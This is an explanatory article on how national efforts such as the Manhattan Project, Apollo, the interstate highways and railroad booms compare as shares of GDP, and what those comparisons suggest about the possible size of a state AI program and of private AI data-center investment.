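# Wartime and megaproject spending as a share of GDP, and what it implies for state AI investment

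## How a national effort is measured against GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total market value of the goods and services that a country produces within its borders in a given period, usually a year. Economists and historians often express the size of a large national undertaking, such as a war, a weapons program or a road network, as a percentage of GDP. Forecasters now do the same for state artificial intelligence (AI) programs, in which a national government directs and largely pays for an effort to build advanced AI. No country has yet attempted such a program at full scale.

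The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at artificial general intelligence, which the Commission described as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain. This was the first of the report's ten key recommendations. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that requires suppliers to fill certain government orders ahead of others. Energy Secretary Chris Wright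 echoed the call in July 2025, according to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The Commission did not name a sum. A common way to estimate the size of such a program is to take what the original cost as a share of GDP and apply that share to today's economy. Small differences in the share change the estimate a good deal. A summary of official projections by the House Budget Committee (2026) put federal spending in 2026 at $7.4 trillion, or 23.3 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of just under $32 trillion. A tenth of one percent of GDP is therefore about $32 billion a year.

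### Why a share and not a sum

Dollar figures from different periods are hard to compare, even when adjusted for inflation. *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, a 2010 comparison by the Congressional Research Service, put the cost of the whole War of 1812 at about $1.6 billion in modern prices, less than half the price of one modern destroyer. But the American economy was then less than 1/1,400th of its 2010 size. In 1813, the peak year, the war took more than 2 percent of output, and the same share of the 2010 economy would have been more than $300 billion. The gap is even wider than it looks, because the $1.6 billion covers the whole war and the $300 billion only one year.

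Forecasters want to know how much of its output a country of a given size was willing to give up, whereas an inflation adjustment gives the modern price of what a past government bought. They therefore use the GDP share, which is spending in a period divided by GDP in the same period. Both figures are in the prices of that time, so the calculation needs no price index. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, typically uses percentages of GDP for the same reason when it compares deficits and debt over time.

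Spending as a share of GDP can mislead because it changes whenever GDP does. A chapter on how much defense spending is too much, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Japan in 2020. Japan cut its defense spending by 1.2 percent that year, but the share rose from 0.99 to 1.02 percent of GDP because the economy shrank by more. In the United States, defense spending is near its highest level since World War II after adjusting for inflation, but its share of GDP has fallen over seven decades because the economy grew faster. People who cite the falling share as proof that the country spends less on defense have misread it, because the share measures the burden on the economy rather than the amount spent.

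One percent of GDP also does not mean the same hardship everywhere. A poor country has less to spare after feeding its people, and the United States of 1813 was poor by modern standards. The Congressional Research Service warned that its war figures come from very different periods and should not be compared as if they were on one scale. That caution applies to every historical share of GDP, though shares are still a much better guide than the sums spent.

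### One program, several percentages

A single program can have more than one GDP share, partly because government money moves in stages. In CBO's terms, Congress first grants budget authority, which is permission to commit a certain amount. An agency then takes on an obligation, for example by signing a contract. Outlays come last, when the agency pays. Outlays are usually the best figure to compare with GDP because they fall closest to when the program uses labor and materials. Published tables do not always use outlays. The Congressional Research Service's table of war costs, for example, used budget authority for Iraq and Afghanistan and outlays for the other wars.

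A program's yearly outlays are used to calculate three measures. *Cumulative cost* is the sum of the outlays over the program's life. *Peak-year share* is the largest yearly outlay as a share of that year's GDP. *Average share* is the mean of the yearly GDP shares.

Suppose a country with a steady GDP of $1 trillion spends $10 billion over five years on an AI program. For the last column, suppose also that all the money goes on chips and that each year's purchases lose a quarter of their original value in every later year.

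| Year | Newly authorized ($bn) | Outlays ($bn) | Outlays as share of GDP | Value of chips at year's end ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.15% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.45% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.25% | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10% | 5.5 |

The peak-year share is 0.45 percent of GDP and the average share is 0.20 percent. Dividing the cumulative cost by one year's GDP gives 1.0 percent, five times the average. Using the money the legislature authorized gives a peak of 0.60 percent in year two, when the government paid out only 0.15 percent. If the whole government budget is $200 billion a year, the program also takes 2.25 percent of federal outlays in its peak year, a figure sometimes quoted without saying that it is a share of outlays. All of these figures are arithmetically correct. If a recession cut GDP to $900 billion in year three, the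 peak-year share would rise to 0.50 percent with no additional spending.

The average share of GDP depends heavily on the chosen start and end dates. Adding two years of planning with almost no spending would lower it from 0.20 to 0.14 percent without changing the peak. This is a good reason to prefer the peak-year share when comparing programs of different lengths, although it describes only one year and no program has to sustain that level.

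Spending on real programs is just as uneven. A current proposal in the President's budget would give the Department of Defense additional money, partly for drones and AI infrastructure (CBO 2026). CBO estimates that the resulting outlays would be $15 billion in 2027, $102 billion in 2028, $113 billion in 2029 and $55 billion in 2030, before falling to $2 billion by 2034. The peak is about 2.7 times the average over those eight years.

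The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon program with federal research on energy technology since the 1973 oil shock. Energy research had the largest cumulative cost of the three, $118 billion in 2008 dollars, but Congress spread the spending over 35 years. In its peak year, it received 0.1 percent of GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for each of the other two.

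### Program, budget category and whole economy

Much confusion comes from comparing programs, budget categories and economy-wide investment, which are different kinds of spending. A program is a single effort with its own goal and sometimes its own accounts. A budget category covers everything a government spends under one heading, such as defense. A country's defense burden is its total military spending as a share of GDP. Economy-wide investment in a technology is broader in that it includes private companies' spending, and no government decides the total.

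The Korean War shows how much the first two measures can differ. The Congressional Research Service put the war's cost at 4.2 percent of GDP in 1952, its peak year, and all defense spending that year at 13.2 percent. Even the smaller figure depends on a judgment about what the United States would have spent without the war, because it was also building up forces elsewhere at the time. The researchers drew a trend line from the average of the three years before the war to the average of the three years after it, and counted only the spending above the line. For World War II they used the prewar average alone. That method would have given a larger figure for Korea, because defense spending was higher after the war than before it.

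Apollo raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In fiscal year 1966 it accounted for $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion, so counting the whole agency gives a total 50% higher.

Economy-wide investment differs from state spending in who decides it. The private AI build-out, meaning what companies invest in data centers, chips and power for AI, is the sum of many commercial bets. Its size is evidence that an economy can put that much into AI, but much weaker evidence that a legislature would vote the same amount, since companies expect to earn their money back. A state program may also displace private investment by buying chips, power or staff that private buyers would otherwise have used. In the extreme case, the government's AI spending rises from nothing to a large share of GDP while the country's total investment in AI stays the same.

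Imported equipment counts toward investment but does not add to GDP. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton noted that AI investment was still making a big contribution to growth, but that its net contribution to GDP was more modest because much of the money went to imported goods. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million, the national accounts subtract $60 million of imports, and GDP rises by $40 million. Dividing the $100 million by GDP is still a sensible way to gauge the scale of the effort, but people often misread the result as the share of national output that consists of AI investment.

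### From yearly spending to computing power

Forecasters of AI usually want to estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

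Their essay, written for the research group Epoch AI, uses the same steps as most such estimates. Multiplying GDP by the share spent gives a yearly budget in dollars. Part of that goes on buildings, power and staff, and the rest buys chips. How much computing speed the chips provide depends on price-performance, the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, which improves from year to year. Because chips differ, forecasters often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The number of operations then depends on how long the chips run and how much of their rated speed the training uses. An error at any step carries through to the end, so a GDP share that is twice too high makes the compute estimate at least roughly twice too high. The method also assumes that chips are available at about the current price, but a very large buyer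 could easily cause a shortage or push the price up.

GDP shares measure spending in a given year, but a training run depends on the stock of chips the program has at that moment, including those it bought earlier. Berg and Ho valued the US stock of hardware relevant to AI training at about $99 billion in mid-2025, writing off each year's purchases over four years. The last column of the table values the invented program's chips the same way. Outlays peak in year three, but the value of the chips peaks in year four. In year five, the government spends only $1.0 billion but has equipment worth $5.5 billion.

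So the peak-year share alone does not show how much compute a program can build up. If the invented country spent $4.5 billion in one year and then stopped, it would have $4.5 billion of chips at the end of that year. If it spent $4.5 billion every year for four years, it would end up with chips worth $11.25 billion after depreciation, two and a half times as much, but the peak-year share would still be 0.45 percent. Roads last for decades after the spending ends, but chips lose most of their value within a few years, so a state that wanted to stay at the front would have to keep buying them.

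### What a past maximum can tell

To estimate state spending on AI from history, a forecaster picks a reference class, which is a set of past cases to compare the new case with. The spending ceiling is the highest share of GDP that this class suggests a state would devote to AI. It depends almost entirely on the choice of class. The ceiling is below one percent of GDP if the class is research programs with a single goal, and in the tens of percent if it is world wars.

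AEI used the word in a different sense when it called history a guide to a "theoretical ceiling" on defense spending. It meant the burden an economy can carry without serious damage. It concluded that American defense spending is well below that level, so the present choice is about priorities, not affordability. The same is true of any AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. A country that can carry a defense budget several times larger can afford such a program, so the limit is how much its government wants to spend.

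A past maximum is a poor forecast because most national efforts come nowhere near it, including some that were announced in the same language. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge the country would face in his listeners' lifetime, apart from preventing war, and described the effort required as the "moral equivalent of war". Federal spending on energy research peaked in 1980 at 0.1 percent of GDP. Forecasters cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo partly because those projects were unusually large and they worked, which makes them a biased sample of what governments do when someone calls for a great national effort. Berg and Ho used the two projects' peak spending as benchmarks but said they were not predicting a national AI project.

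A past maximum is not a hard limit either. The Congressional Research Service estimates that World War I cost the United States 13.6 percent of GDP at its peak in 1919. An analyst in 1939 could reasonably have taken that as the most the country would ever spend on a war, but in 1945 it spent 35.8 percent. A program may also cost less than its government would have been willing to pay. Early in 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service described as essentially a "blank check" for the Manhattan Project, while knowing almost nothing about it. The project's peak-year share of GDP reflects what the bomb actually cost, but the government might well have funded a more expensive one.

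## What budget records show about the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion over five fiscal years, and Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen. The Congressional Research Service used these totals in its 2009 comparison of the two programs with federal energy research.

| Program | Cost at the time ($bn) | Cost in 2008 dollars ($bn) | Yearly average in 2008 dollars ($bn) | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
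|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 2.2 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 19.4 | 98 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | – | 40 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | – | 118 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Apollo took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project but more than twice the share of the federal budget, because the wartime budget was much larger relative to GDP. The federal government spent a little over 40 percent of GDP at the height of World War II and about 17 percent in 1966. A project costing 0.4 percent of GDP therefore took about 1 percent of the wartime budget, compared with a little over 2 percent of the 1966 budget.

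The two totals also measure different stages of spending. The Manhattan figures are expenditures, taken from *The New World*, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's 1962 official history, which the U.S. Department of Energy still calls the best reference work on the project. The Apollo figures are appropriations, so NASA's actual payments probably lagged somewhat behind them.

NASA's accounts differ on what counts as Apollo spending. The $19.4 billion total includes the first studies but excludes the Skylab space station and the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union. Another NASA history gives $25.4 billion, almost a third more, without explaining the calculation. Of the $19.4 billion, NASA spent $6.4 billion, about a third, on the Saturn V rockets, $3.7 billion on the command and service modules, and $2.2 billion on the lunar modules.

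### The Manhattan Project's peak year

A note under the Congressional Research Service's table gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year. This is odd, because the United States dropped the bombs in August 1945 and the project was winding down by 1946.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on Hewlett and Anderson's history, puts the project's spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, with 1944 the most expensive year. Statista gives $2.19 billion for August 1942 through the end of 1946. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves about $0.3 billion for 1946, or 0.13 percent of that year's GDP.

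The sum is much larger for 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *The Manhattan Project* that the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day on the project that year, which comes to about $0.9 billion. GDP was about $225 billion, so the share was 0.41 percent. Spending reached $100 million a month in the middle of the year (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). A full year at that rate would have come to 0.53 percent of GDP, but the project did not sustain it that long. Employment followed the same course, peaking in June 1944 (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2013).

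Fiscal year 1946, which began in July 1945 and included the last weeks of the war, does not fit the note either. According to *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), War Department officials told a House subcommittee in February 1945 that the project had spent $1.2 billion. That left only about $1.0 billion for the next 22 months. Spending 0.4 percent of GDP in fiscal 1946 would have taken about $0.9 billion of it, leaving almost nothing for the spring of 1945, when the plants were working to finish the first bombs.

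The Congressional Research Service's percentages also point to a wartime year. If a program took 1.0 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP, total outlays were about 40 percent of GDP. Outlays were that high in 1944 and 1945 but fell to about a quarter of GDP in fiscal 1946. The year in the note is therefore probably a mistake, and the 0.4 percent is sound.

### Why other published shares differ

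Published estimates also include 0.9 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.7 or 0.8 percent for Apollo. The 0.9 comes from a table in *Just how much are we spending on AI?* by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, which lists the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars and describes every figure as peak single-year spending. Consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, so $36 billion today equals about $2 billion then, which is the cost of the whole project. Dividing that total by the GDP of 1945 alone gives 0.88 percent, roughly double the true peak-year share.

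His $59 billion figure for Apollo is about $5.9 billion in 1966 prices, but Apollo received only $3.0 billion that year. The larger sum matches NASA's total outlays for fiscal 1966 in the federal budget's historical tables. Berg and Ho state that their 0.8 percent is for NASA, and it also implies spending of about $6 billion. The gap between 0.7 and 0.8 percent probably comes from the choice of GDP figure. Fiscal 1966 ended in June, and GDP over those twelve months was about $780 billion, compared with $815 billion for the calendar year.

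The Congressional Research Service gives a third figure for NASA in 1966, $4.5 billion, which is a little under 0.6 percent of GDP. This figure seems to cover only NASA's research and development account, not construction or staff. Counting everything NASA paid out that year roughly doubles Apollo's share.

| What the figure counts | Spending ($bn) | GDP ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project in 1944 | 0.9 | 225 | 0.41% |
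| Manhattan Project in 1946 | 0.3 | 228 | 0.13% |
| Manhattan Project, whole wartime cost over 1945 GDP | 2.0 | 228 | 0.88% |
| Apollo in 1966 | 3.0 | 815 | 0.37% |
| NASA in 1966, research and development account | 4.5 | 815 | 0.55% |
| NASA in 1966, all outlays | 5.9 | 815 | 0.72% |

The United States spent about 0.4 percent of GDP in a single year on the Manhattan Project, and about the same share on Apollo. The 0.7 or 0.8 percent figure is a fair measure of the whole civilian space effort, including science and aeronautics that had little to do with the Moon. The 0.9 percent figure should not be used to forecast yearly spending. In an economy of just under $32 trillion, using it instead of 0.4 percent would add about $160 billion a year to the forecast.

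Average shares are much lower than any of these. Apollo cost in total about 0.16 percent of the combined GDP of its fourteen years, and the Manhattan Project cost about 0.2 percent over five.

### Where the bomb money went

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, lists the costs through 1945 by site and gives Hewlett and Anderson's split between "plant" and "operations". Their history does not define the two terms, but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off costs, while operations means wages, electricity and the like.

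| Site or purpose | Cost ($m) | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
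| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, together received 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapons, received 4 percent. Los Alamos and the separate research budget line together made up less than 8 percent.

Part of the Manhattan Project's cost came from pursuing several methods at once in case some failed. A uranium bomb needs the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Nobody knew in 1942 which method of separating it would work on an industrial scale, so the Army built one plant that forced uranium gas through porous barriers (K-25, $512 million) and another that used magnetic fields (Y-12, $478 million). Together, these plants took 52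 percent of the budget. Hanford was a further hedge, since it produced plutonium, which offered a different route to a bomb.

No single enrichment plant was enough, so engineers ran three in sequence. A small thermal plant raised the uranium-235 content from 0.72 to 0.86 percent, K-25 raised it to 23 percent, and Y-12 raised it to an average of 84 percent. The heavy water plants were a backup for the Hanford reactors, and the project never used their heavy water on a large scale.

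Manhattan Project spending peaked about a year before the first test because so much of it went to construction. Those construction costs also make the average cost per bomb misleading. Brookings divided wartime spending by the four devices the project had produced and got $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but the next bomb would have cost far less because the factories were already built.

### How Congress paid for it

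The government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000 (Atomic Archive). The American effort from 1939 to 1941 cost about $15 million in total, an amount the Army later spent in six days. The first estimate for the bomb project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, had recommended a $400 million program, which President Roosevelt approved.

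The Manhattan Project had spent $1.2 billion by February 1945, about eight times the first estimate, which stopped at 1944. The final cost was almost fifteen times the estimate, but that comparison is slightly unfair because it includes later spending that the estimate didn't cover.

The money for the Manhattan Project came out of the general war budget. According to a February 1945 memorandum by Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, the project drew on appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and on "Expediting Production," a fund he supervised. When the War Department asked for more, officials told the House subcommittee on military appropriations in closed session that a secret project was one reason the sums were so large.

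By then the project was getting harder to keep secret. It employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress had heard from constituents about waste and expensive housing. The War Department had refused to let Harry Truman's Senate investigating committee visit Hanford. Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the appropriations subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for the time being.

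The congressional leaders who gave the project its "blank check" may have known more than the Congressional Research Service suggests. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* cites General Leslie Groves, who managed the project, as saying that the leaders of both houses knew it was important and told other members not to question it. Either way, Congress as a whole never debated whether an atomic bomb was worth 0.4 percent of GDP. That share is evidence of what a president and a few officials could spend inside a very large war budget. Apollo's share is better evidence of what legislators will vote for in peacetime, because Congress knew what it was funding.

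### Energy research after the 1973 oil crisis

Funding for federal energy research rose quickly after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Between 1975 and 1980 it averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's average and well above the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. But its peak share of GDP was much smaller, because the economy had grown and Apollo's spending was far more concentrated, with a peak of roughly $15 billion in 2008 dollars.

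Whether a budget is "Manhattan-sized" depends heavily on whether it is compared with the Manhattan Project's average yearly spending or its peak share of GDP. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service calculated that energy research funding, then about $3 billion a year, would have to rise to at least $4 billion to match the project's yearly average and quadruple to match its peak share of GDP.

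Analysts have generally judged the energy programs of the 1970s less successful than the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Some thought the large demonstration projects were too elaborate and too loosely connected to either research or the market. The best-known case is the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to back projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had withdrawn its support. Energy research budgets shrank through the 1980s and did not recover when oil prices rose again between 2004 and 2008.

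The difference between 0.4 and 0.1 percent of GDP does not prove that spending determined which programs succeeded. The Congressional Research Service put more weight on the lack of a single goal and the need to sell the results to private customers. A bigger budget would not have solved either problem or kept oil prices high.

### Costs outside the program accounts

Program accounts leave out what other agencies contributed. The Army Air Forces spent $76 million in 1996 dollars on modifying 46 bombers to carry the atomic bombs and on training and supplying their crews. Brookings excludes this from its total, which it would raise by less than half a percent. A larger omission may be the 14,000 tons of silver that the project used for electromagnet coils without having to buy it. The government transferred the silver to the project because the armed forces needed copper for ammunition (We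 Are The Mighty's *The insane costs of the first atomic bombs*).

The accounts also leave out the Manhattan Project's priority over other users. Its AAA rating put its orders ahead of almost everyone else's, and by one 1943 estimate it was taking more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel. The project's budget did not include the losses of any builder who had to wait months for steel. Because the government controlled prices and materials during the war, a dollar of project spending could buy more than a dollar's worth of scarce goods, so 0.4 percent of GDP probably understates the burden.

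Electricity and labor use give a rough check on the recorded spending. Oak Ridge used about 1 percent of the country's electricity. About half a million people worked on the project at some point, almost 1 percent of the civilian labor force, but that count, like the 0.9 percent of GDP figure, has the flaw of adding up several years. At its peak the project directly employed about 125,000 people, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the labor force, and suppliers employed others, perhaps as many again. The true burden could easily have been 50 percent higher than the recorded one, but these figures don't suggest it was ten times as high.

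The accounts are least useful for judging what the government would have paid if the work had cost more. Each estimate for the bomb was far too low, and the government kept paying. When War Department officials asked for more money in February 1945, with $1.2 billion already spent, the House subcommittee showed no opposition. The government also spent about $3 billion on the B-29 bomber, about 50% more than on the atomic bomb. This is evidence that it would have paid more for the bomb, but Engel's threat of an investigation suggests that it could not have done so quietly for long.

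Apollo's budget is harder to interpret. Its funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and then declined. Yearly totals don't show whether a program's budget fell because its most expensive development work was finished or because legislators lost interest.

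## What investment statistics show about highways, railroads and private AI spending

The interstate highways took decades to build, and drivers paid for most of the work through fuel taxes. Congress first voted money specifically for them in 1952, but only $25 million a year. The program began in earnest with the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* (1998), a compilation of the system's cost records, the act raised the planned length to 41,000 miles and committed the federal government to pay 90 percent of the cost, with the states paying the rest. It also set up the Highway Trust Fund, which received revenue from federal gasoline taxes and other taxes on road users. President Eisenhower had insisted that the program pay for itself without adding to the deficit, so the fund paid for construction as the tax money came in.

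The last official estimate of the Interstate System's total cost, in 1991, was $128.9 billion, including a federal share of $114.3 billion. Congress had debated a program of $27 billion over ten years. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Golden Fleece Why Was The $27 Billion Estimate So Wrong?* traces that number to the Bureau of Public Roads' 1955 estimate of $23.2 billion. The bureau used 1954 prices, left out more than 2,000 miles of city routes, and assumed that builders would mostly improve existing rural roads. General Lucius Clay, who drew up Eisenhower's financing plan, added $4 billion for more urban roads and noted that this would not meet the whole need, but legislators then forgot the qualifications.

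Inflation explains much of the overrun. Higher unit prices accounted for 52 percent of the increase between the 1965 and 1991 estimates, and land for another 10 percent. The agency classed only 3 percent as construction overruns.

The dollar cost of the interstates almost quintupled, but the yearly burden as a share of GDP stayed close to the plan. Spending $27 billion over the ten years from 1957 would have taken about 0.45 percent of GDP a year. Between the estimates of 1961 and 1970, the states and the federal government committed another $30.8 billion, or about $3.3 billion a year, which was between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of GDP. The program took more than thirty years instead of ten, and at the end of 1989 it still had $12.9 billion of work left.

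The trust fund probably explains this. Fuel taxes limited what the program could spend in a year, so higher costs delayed the roads. The Manhattan Project had no such limit and got more money whenever its costs rose. A state AI program with a fixed yearly revenue would have to delay work when costs ran over, as the highway program did, and the delay would hurt it more because its chips would lose value in the meantime.

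### Interstates alone or all roads

Published figures for the interstates are several times higher than 0.4 percent. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a March 2026 draft by Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh, gives an average of 1.6 percent of GDP for 1956 to 1973. Tunguz lists "Interstate Highways" at 2.0 percent of GDP in 1964.

Both figures appear to cover spending on every road in the country. The Federal Highway Administration's *Total Disbursements for Highways, by Function* records what all levels of government spent on roads of every kind. In 1964 they spent $8.25 billion on construction and other capital outlay, $3.06 billion on maintenance, $1.67 billion on administration, highway police and bond interest, and $0.75 billion on repaying debt. The total was $13.7 billion, or 2.0 percent of GDP. Tunguz's figure of $142 billion in 2025 dollars also comes to about $13.7 billion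 in 1964 prices, so he appears to have counted all of this spending, including highway police and debt repayment, as interstate construction.

The March figure of 1.6 percent is a narrower measure but still much too broad. It probably combines construction and maintenance on all roads, which together averaged about 1.6 percent of GDP from 1956 to 1968. Van Nieuwerburgh later lowered the figure to 1.1 percent, close to the average for construction alone.

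The best figure for the interstates alone is the total in the 1975 cost estimate, by which time the states and the federal government had committed $52.9 billion. That is 0.37 percent of total GDP from 1956 to 1973, which was about $14.3 trillion. The dates do not match perfectly, and commitments come before payments, but neither problem is large enough to explain the difference between 0.37 percent and 1.6 percent.

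| What the figure counts | Period | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate System alone | 1956–73 | 0.4% |
| Construction on all roads | 1956–68 | 1.2% |
| Construction and maintenance on all roads | 1956–68 | 1.6% |
| All road spending, including police and debt repayment | 1964 only | 2.0% |

The interstates therefore cost about as much each year, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did in its peak year, and the spending lasted almost two decades. This is useful evidence that American voters will accept spending 0.4 percent of GDP on a civilian program over a long period, at least when the people who pay the tax can also use the result, which they could not do with a secret AI program.

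Some of the interstate money would have gone to roads anyway. Construction of all roads was already 1.0 percent of GDP in 1955, before the act, and peaked at 1.3 percent in 1958. The interstates took about 0.4 percent, so total road construction rose by less than the program's size, and other roads must have received a smaller share of GDP than before.

### Railroads, electricity and telecoms

Private companies paid for most of the other building booms that economists compare with AI. Van Nieuwerburgh revised his averages for these booms between March and September 2026, when he presented a new version of the paper at the Brookings Institution. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the new figures for railroads and telecoms. Van Nieuwerburgh gave the full set in a podcast interview, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026).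 The journalist 许 published a Chinese transcript of the interview in *史上最大投资潮*.

| Investment boom | March 2026 draft | September 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.7% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% (1996–2003) |
| AI, projected | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.6% (2025–2032) |

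The size of the revisions suggests that these numbers are rough. In six months, the estimate for electrification fell by half and the one for telecoms rose by more than a third, which reversed their order. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the interview that the historical estimates were not all calculated on the same basis and that he was not aiming for false precision. For example, his railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, which makes it somewhat too low. Railroads are the largest of the past booms in both versions, and that ranking is probably reliable.

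All of these are averages over many years, and single years were much higher. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, the financial historian Ahamed (2026) wrote that railroad construction averaged about 2.5 percent of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, but reached $400 million a year, or nearly 5 percent, at its peak in the early 1870s. Van Nieuwerburgh also found years above 4 percent. Tunguz gives 6.0 percent for 1870, but his dollar figure for that year is equivalent to roughly $700 million in the prices of the time, far above Ahamed's peak, so his estimate is best left aside.

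The projected 2.8 percent of GDP for AI is larger than the railroads' average share, but railroad investment peaked at well over 1.5 times that projection. People often confuse the average with the peak. A Columbia Business School article about the March draft, for example, described the AI figure as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak".

Estimates of investment during the telecoms boom depend as much on the category counted as on the years chosen. Van Nieuwerburgh's averages are 0.8 and 1.1 percent of GDP, and Tunguz gives 1.2 percent for 2000. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the peak at about 1.5 percent. Ahamed wrote that investment climbed to nearly 5 percent, but he counted all information technology, including the office computers companies bought.

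Railroad investment peaked so far above its average because investors kept changing their minds. The network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction. In September 1873 Jay Cooke's bank failed. Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental line, had raised only $14 million, and had put his depositors' money into the railroad to keep it going. Within two years a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and new construction almost ceased. Two smaller booms followed, and both ended in busts.

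Spending by a state program would probably fluctuate less than this private investment did. Legislatures also cut budgets, as Congress did with Apollo's, but a bank failure does not usually lead them to do so within weeks. A single year of private investment at 5 percent of GDP, reached when credit was easy, is not evidence that an economy could sustain that level.

### How the AI projection works

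Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for AI starts with the cost of one campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads leave about 167 MW for the computers, enough for roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips at about $4 million a rack. With networking and other equipment, the computing hardware costs $5.6 billion. The building costs another $2.2 billion and the power connections $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Five such campuses draw a gigawatt (GW), so a gigawatt of capacity costs $41 billion.

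Van Nieuwerburgh next estimates how much capacity companies will finish. In the September version, he projects that they will complete 183 GW in the United States from 2025 through 2032 and another 117 GW after that. According to EconoTimes, he assumes the remaining 227 GW, or 43 percent of the capacity in his model, will never be built. This is a sensible precaution, since developers often announce more than they build.

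At $41 billion per gigawatt, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. The projected total is higher, at $10.3 trillion, because Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that the cost of a gigawatt rises by 4 percent a year from its 2025 level, and because he also counts the money that builders will spend by 2032 on the 117 GW they finish later. The total averages about $1.3 trillion a year over eight years, or 3.63 percent of GDP, which would average about $35.5 trillion over the period.

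The March calculation was simpler. Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied 200 GW by $41 billion per gigawatt to get $8.2 trillion, then spread it over eight years. Assuming that GDP would grow by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, he got 2.8 percent of GDP. The September version has fewer gigawatts finished by 2032, but it includes rising costs and work on unfinished projects. Slower assumed GDP growth explains only a small part of the increase. With 5 percent growth, the September total would still be about 3.5 percent of GDP. If AI raised growth to 4 percent a year after inflation, the share would be about 3 percent.

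The projection depends heavily on how many gigawatts companies finish, and there are good reasons to doubt they will finish 183. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200 MW campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 average households. Running continuously, 183 GW of such campuses would use as much as 156 million households, more than the country has.

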